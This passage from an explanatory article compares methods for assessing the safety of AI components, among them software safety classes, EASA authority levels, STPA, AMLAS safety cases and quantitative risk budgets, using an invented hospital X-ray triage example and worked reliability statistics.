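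The shutdown system limits the worst outcome, but operators who trust a reassuring forecast may wait longer to act, and the shutdown system then has to intervene more often. On that reading, the forecasts belong at level C, and the developers would have to state which technology class their neural networks are in. As with the emergency doctor's telephone call, the disagreement is about what people do once they have the software.

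ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project entry, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, and part 3 as examples. BSI states that the scope does not change, so the series will still cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the entry for part 3, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published by early December 2026, so manufacturers still have a classification scheme but no binding requirements to accompany it.

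### How much authority passes to the machine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a different second axis. In a concept paper from 2024 it sorts AI by how much authority the person keeps. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and level 3 AI decides and acts largely by itself. Each level has two halves, and the X-ray software could be at any of them:

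| EASA level | Division of authority | A version of the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI supports perception and analysis | Marks suspicious areas on the image |
| 1B | AI supports a person's decision | Proposes an order, which the radiologist accepts or rejects |
| 2A | AI acts under a person's direction | Sorts the list, and the radiologist can take over at any time |
| 2B | AI and person share decisions and adapt to each other | Divides the reading with the radiologist and revises the division during the day |
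| 3A | AI decides, and a person can overrule it | Reports normal images alone, but staff can reopen them |
| 3B | AI decides, and nobody can overrule it | Reports normal images alone and closes them |

EASA uses this scale alongside a judgement about harm, so what an applicant has to demonstrate depends on both the level of AI and how critical the system is. For example, an AI that suggests films to passengers could have complete authority and still need little assurance.

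Unlike a software safety class, the scale shows whether someone must approve the order before it takes effect. The versions at 1B and 2A could have the same model and the same worst outcome, but at 2A nobody has to approve the order. The scale's weakness is that it records the authority people have on paper. When radiologists stop reading the bottom of the list on the day of the scan, the software's order in effect determines which patients wait until morning. A manufacturer who looked only at the design would leave the level unchanged, because the design is still the same.

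### From losses to unsafe actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that begins with the whole hospital instead of the component. Nancy Leveson developed it on the principle that safety is a problem of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because a person or machine gives the wrong instruction, or fails to give a necessary one, while every part works.

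The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. For the X-ray list, the loss is a patient's death or lasting injury from late treatment. The hazardous state is an urgent X-ray that has gone unread for more than an hour.

They then draw a diagram of what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. The software controls the order of the list, the radiologist controls what is read and when, and the manager controls staffing and targets. As feedback, the manager sees average waiting times and the radiologist hears from the ward, but the software receives no data on how long an image has waited.

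For each control action, the analysts next ask how it could be unsafe. STPA gives them four possibilities to go through. Applied to the action "move an X-ray up the list", they might produce this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The software leaves a collapsed lung near the bottom on an evening when nobody will read that far before morning |
| The instruction itself causes the hazard | The software moves 60 harmless images ahead of an urgent one |
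| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software moves the image up after the last radiologist has gone home |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The image moves up, but sinks again as new ones arrive |

The last step is to look for causes. In the first row, the software may leave the image low on the list because its training data contained few X-rays from portable scanners, or because retraining led it to treat such images as routine. But the patient waits until morning only because nobody corrects the mistake, and that has causes outside the model. The radiologists believe that the bottom of the list is safe, the screen does not show how long each image has waited, and the manager sees an average that keeps improving.

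Each cause suggests a requirement. The manufacturer could add portable-scanner images to the training data and show the longest wait in red at the top of the screen. The hospital could forbid anyone from ending a shift while that day's images are unread. Only the first measure changes the learned component, and an analyst working through the IEC 62304 decision tree might not have found any of them.

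This answers the objection that harm can occur without a failed component better than the other methods do. But it takes more of other people's time, because the manufacturer's engineers need staff who know how the department works to help draw the diagram, and a second hospital may work differently. STPA also produces a list of requirements rather than a class, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much evidence each requirement needs.

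Only testing can show whether STPA finds more than failure mode analysis does on learned systems. The developers of the hydrogen system recommend it as a complement to traditional techniques because it captures interactions between AI, people and procedures. This is a reason to expect different findings, but it doesn't show how much they differ. Analysts using STPA may also draw different diagrams of the same department, just as the two English hospital teams produced different lists of failures. A fair test would give the X-ray list to several teams for each method and compare their findings with a year of incident reports.

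### An argued case instead of a class

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The developer divides the main claim into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one, and a reviewer can then challenge any step.

For learned components, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. As Mohseni and colleagues describe it, Hawkins's team took an earlier cycle of four stages, from data to deployment, and put two more in front, to connect the hazards of the whole system with requirements for the model. The maker of the X-ray list might go through the six stages as follows:

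| Stage | What the manufacturer has to argue | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A low score on an urgent image can delay treatment, and the hospital can tolerate only so many such scores | Hazard analysis with hospital staff |
| Safety requirements | The model is safe enough if it finds at least 95% of urgent images from each type of scanner | Waiting times, and harm per hour of delay |
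| Data | The images represent the patients, scanners and illnesses that the model will meet | Counts of urgent images by scanner |
| Training | The developers chose a suitable model and did not tune it to the test images | Records of development |
| Verification | The trained model meets the requirement on images that nobody used in training | Results by scanner, with diagnoses from later CT scans |
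| Deployment | The model still meets it in the hospital, and somebody will notice if it stops doing so | Trial operation, and alarms for long waits |

The model that finds 98.9% of urgent images from fixed scanners and 60% from portable ones would fail at the fifth stage. Under IEC 62304, the same model could meet the class C requirements with its 95% average. The outcomes differ because, in the second stage, somebody turned the hazard into a requirement for each type of scanner.

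That is also where the method is vulnerable. If nobody thinks of portable scanners, the requirement is set at 95% overall, the evidence shows that it is met, and the argument looks complete. The manufacturer writes the case, and people tend to look for evidence that favours their own argument. Boeing could have written a tidy argument for its rating of the MCAS software, using simulator tests to support the claim that pilots would react in time. A sceptical reviewer might have asked which alarms would be sounding, but a safety case doesn't ensure that anyone asks.

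Some of the work therefore falls to the reviewer. An auditor can check fairly quickly whether a class C file contains a detailed design. Judging whether a set of images represents the patients of a particular hospital takes knowledge of statistics and radiology, and two auditors may want different amounts of evidence. The method is also easy to combine with others. For instance, the ISO/IEC report allows developers to use an assurance case, a more general name for the same thing, to present their overall argument for accepting an AI component.

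### A budget for each kind of harm

The alternative least like failure consequence analysis is to set a limit on how often each kind of harm may happen. Warg, Johansson and colleagues propose this for automated cars in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020). Several of them worked for companies developing such cars.

They object to the usual hazard analysis partly because it takes exposure as given. Suppose a fault limits a car's brakes to a deceleration of four metres per second squared. With a human driver, the analyst asks how often people need to brake harder than that. An automated car that knows about the fault can drive more slowly and leave a longer gap, so how often it needs to brake hard depends on its own decisions. The list of situations is also practically endless, and nobody can show it is complete.

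In their procedure, the developer first defines consequence classes, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one, and gives each a maximum frequency. The developer then divides all possible incidents into types, so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one. One type might be a collision with a pedestrian at less than ten kilometres an hour. In an invented example, 70% of these collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all n incident types have to stay within the limit:

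f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + … + f(j, n) < acceptable frequency of j

Each incident type then becomes a numerical safety goal, such as keeping slow collisions with pedestrians below a certain rate. The goal applies whether a collision comes from a bug, a worn-out part or a functional insufficiency, causes that car engineers otherwise handle under separate standards.

A hospital could set a budget for the X-ray list in the same way. Suppose it accepts at most one death from delay per 10,000 urgent X-rays. Among patients who wait one to four hours, 0.1% die of the delay, and among those who wait longer, 2% do. Nobody dies of a wait under an hour. If f₁ and f₂ are the shares of urgent X-rays in the two groups, the hospital needs

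0.001 × f₁ + 0.02 × f₂ < 0.0001

If 2% of urgent X-rays wait one to four hours, they use up a fifth of the budget, so no more than 0.4% may wait more than four hours. The model misses 5% of urgent X-rays. If each missed image would otherwise wait more than four hours, other safeguards have to catch at least 92% of the misses. A duty radiologist who overlooks 40% of the misses catches too few, and the hospital would have about four deaths per 10,000 urgent X-rays instead of one.

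The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference. The software safety class only establishes that the list can cause a death, while the budget adds a testable requirement for how good the safeguard has to be.

A limit on the total can also be met when the harm falls unfairly on one group. Patients X-rayed at the bedside are a tenth of the urgent patients. If all the long waits fell on this group, 4% of its patients could wait more than four hours without breaking the limit. Warg and colleagues give the example of a car that meets its limit for deaths, but all the dead are children because children are harder to detect. They regard that as hardly acceptable, and the developer would have to set separate limits to prevent it.

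They also expect people to dislike a document that permits a certain number of deaths per hour of driving. They answer that existing standards permit deaths too, but less openly. They leave society and customers to decide what the limits should be.

The main weakness is that someone has to know what share of each incident type leads to each kind of harm. Car engineers can consult decades of accident statistics and crash research, but few hospitals know how many additional deaths result when patients with a collapsed lung wait three hours instead of two.

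### How BMW set its budget

BMW's framework for its first car that lets the driver look away is a working example, since the company used it to get the system approved. The car drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Werling and colleagues derive the limit from human drivers, and require that

k × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers

where k is a safety margin greater than 1. The condition has to hold separately for all injuries, for severe and fatal ones together, and for deaths. In their illustrative figures, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count.

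The engineers then divide the limit among traffic scenarios. For a sudden event, such as a slower car cutting in, the rate of injury is

rate of the scenario × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where each probability assumes that the previous event has happened. Suppose cars cut in once every ten hours, half of all wrong reactions end in a collision, and 1% of collisions injure someone severely. If BMW allowed this scenario a tenth of the total, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the system could react wrongly to about three in 100,000 such cars.

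Engineers first set the probability of a wrong reaction to 1, as analysts do under IEC 62304. If the resulting risk is still a tiny part of the risk budget, they accept it. Otherwise they can restrict where the car drives itself or write a safety requirement. Assuming certain failure works well here because engineers use it only to screen out harmless scenarios, not to decide how much work the others need.

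BMW kept integrity levels, however. Engineers still assign each safety requirement a level from QM to ASIL D because they have no generally accepted statistical method for showing how reliable software is. The budget covers mistakes they can count, such as missed pedestrians, while they address bugs through careful work at the prescribed level. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that older schemes give numerical failure rates for each integrity level but no equally numerical way to choose the level. Working backwards from an injury rate narrows that gap.

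The two proposals also differ on completeness. Warg and colleagues' list of incident types is complete by definition, since any incident that fits no other type can go into a remainder category. Werling and colleagues write that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. Both can be right, because a developer can easily define a category for everything else but still has to estimate how often incidents in it will happen.

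### What it takes to prove a low failure rate

A budget is worth little unless somebody can show that the product keeps to it. Suppose a component fails in a proportion p of independent trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p

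In the invented hospital with 20 urgent X-rays a day, that leads to the following testing times:

| Rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 411 years |

The test can continue after one failure, but the number of trials needed rises from about 3/p to 4.7/p. Showing that long waits stay within the hospital's 0.4% limit would take about 750 urgent X-rays without a long wait, or five to six weeks. Proving directly that no more than one patient in 10,000 dies of a delay would take four years, and the manufacturer would probably have retrained the model by then.

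For BMW's illustrative limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, the same rule gives 20 million hours of driving without such an injury. A hundred cars driving day and night would need nearly 23 years to reach that total. Engineers call this the approval trap, because they would have to build the car and then drive it for decades before selling it.

BMW's approach is to test the parts separately and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, adding a little because a sensor that has never failed may still do so. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same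 estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 270,000 successful stops, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the rate is below that figure.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the failures of the second and third sensors had a correlation of only 0.1, those two would fail together in about 2.5 of 10,000 encounters, more than 20 times the estimate for the whole system. The three sensors are a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so they have less in common than two X-ray models trained on the same images. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first calculation and examine dependence later.

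Actual use can supply some of the missing trials. Functional safety standards allow this and call it "proven in use". According to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, the developer must document the conditions of use, show a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures with a reporting system that would have caught them, and show that any differences in the new use introduce no dangerous faults. Whether this can work for AI is still an open question. Four hundred hospitals could collect 30,000 urgent X-rays in four days, but those days would include no new scanner software and perhaps no winter influenza. The failure count would also be reliable only if staff noticed each missed image.

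### The alternatives and the five premises

The next table compares the alternatives on the five premises of failure consequence analysis. The column headed "A second axis" covers both the ISO/IEC scheme and EASA's levels.

| Premise | Class C by default | A second axis | STPA | Safety case or risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be described in advance | Not needed to set the class | Needed, but developers can conclude that they lack the methods | Analysts describe unsafe actions instead | A case needs it; a budget needs a list of incidents, not causes |
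| The worst harm can be bounded from the intended use | Not needed | Needed to decide what counts as a safety function or a critical system | Less important, because analysts can include habits and misuse | A budget replaces it with how often each harm occurs, under stated conditions |
| Parts can be judged separately | Not needed | Needed for usage level D | Not assumed | Needed when engineers calculate the whole from its parts |
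| Outside safeguards hold when the part fails | Not needed | Needed for usage levels C and D | Analysts examine the safeguards too | Testers can measure it, given enough trials |
| Analysts agree, and the result stays right | Yes, as long as nobody asks for an exemption | Doubtful between technology classes II and III | Doubtful, because diagrams differ | Depends on the reviewers and on monitoring after sale |

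Defaulting to class C does best in the table because it requires the least judgement. It is the only alternative that lets a manufacturer decide how carefully to build a component without first judging the consequences of failure, though a manufacturer that wants a lower class must still judge them. Users of ISO/IEC's scheme have to recognise which functions are safety functions. EASA asks how critical the system is, STPA starts with a list of losses, and the first stage of AMLAS takes its hazards from an analysis of the whole system. A risk budget needs the most detailed judgement, because knowing that a delay can kill is enough for class C, while the hospital's budget depended on knowing that a long delay kills one patient in fifty.
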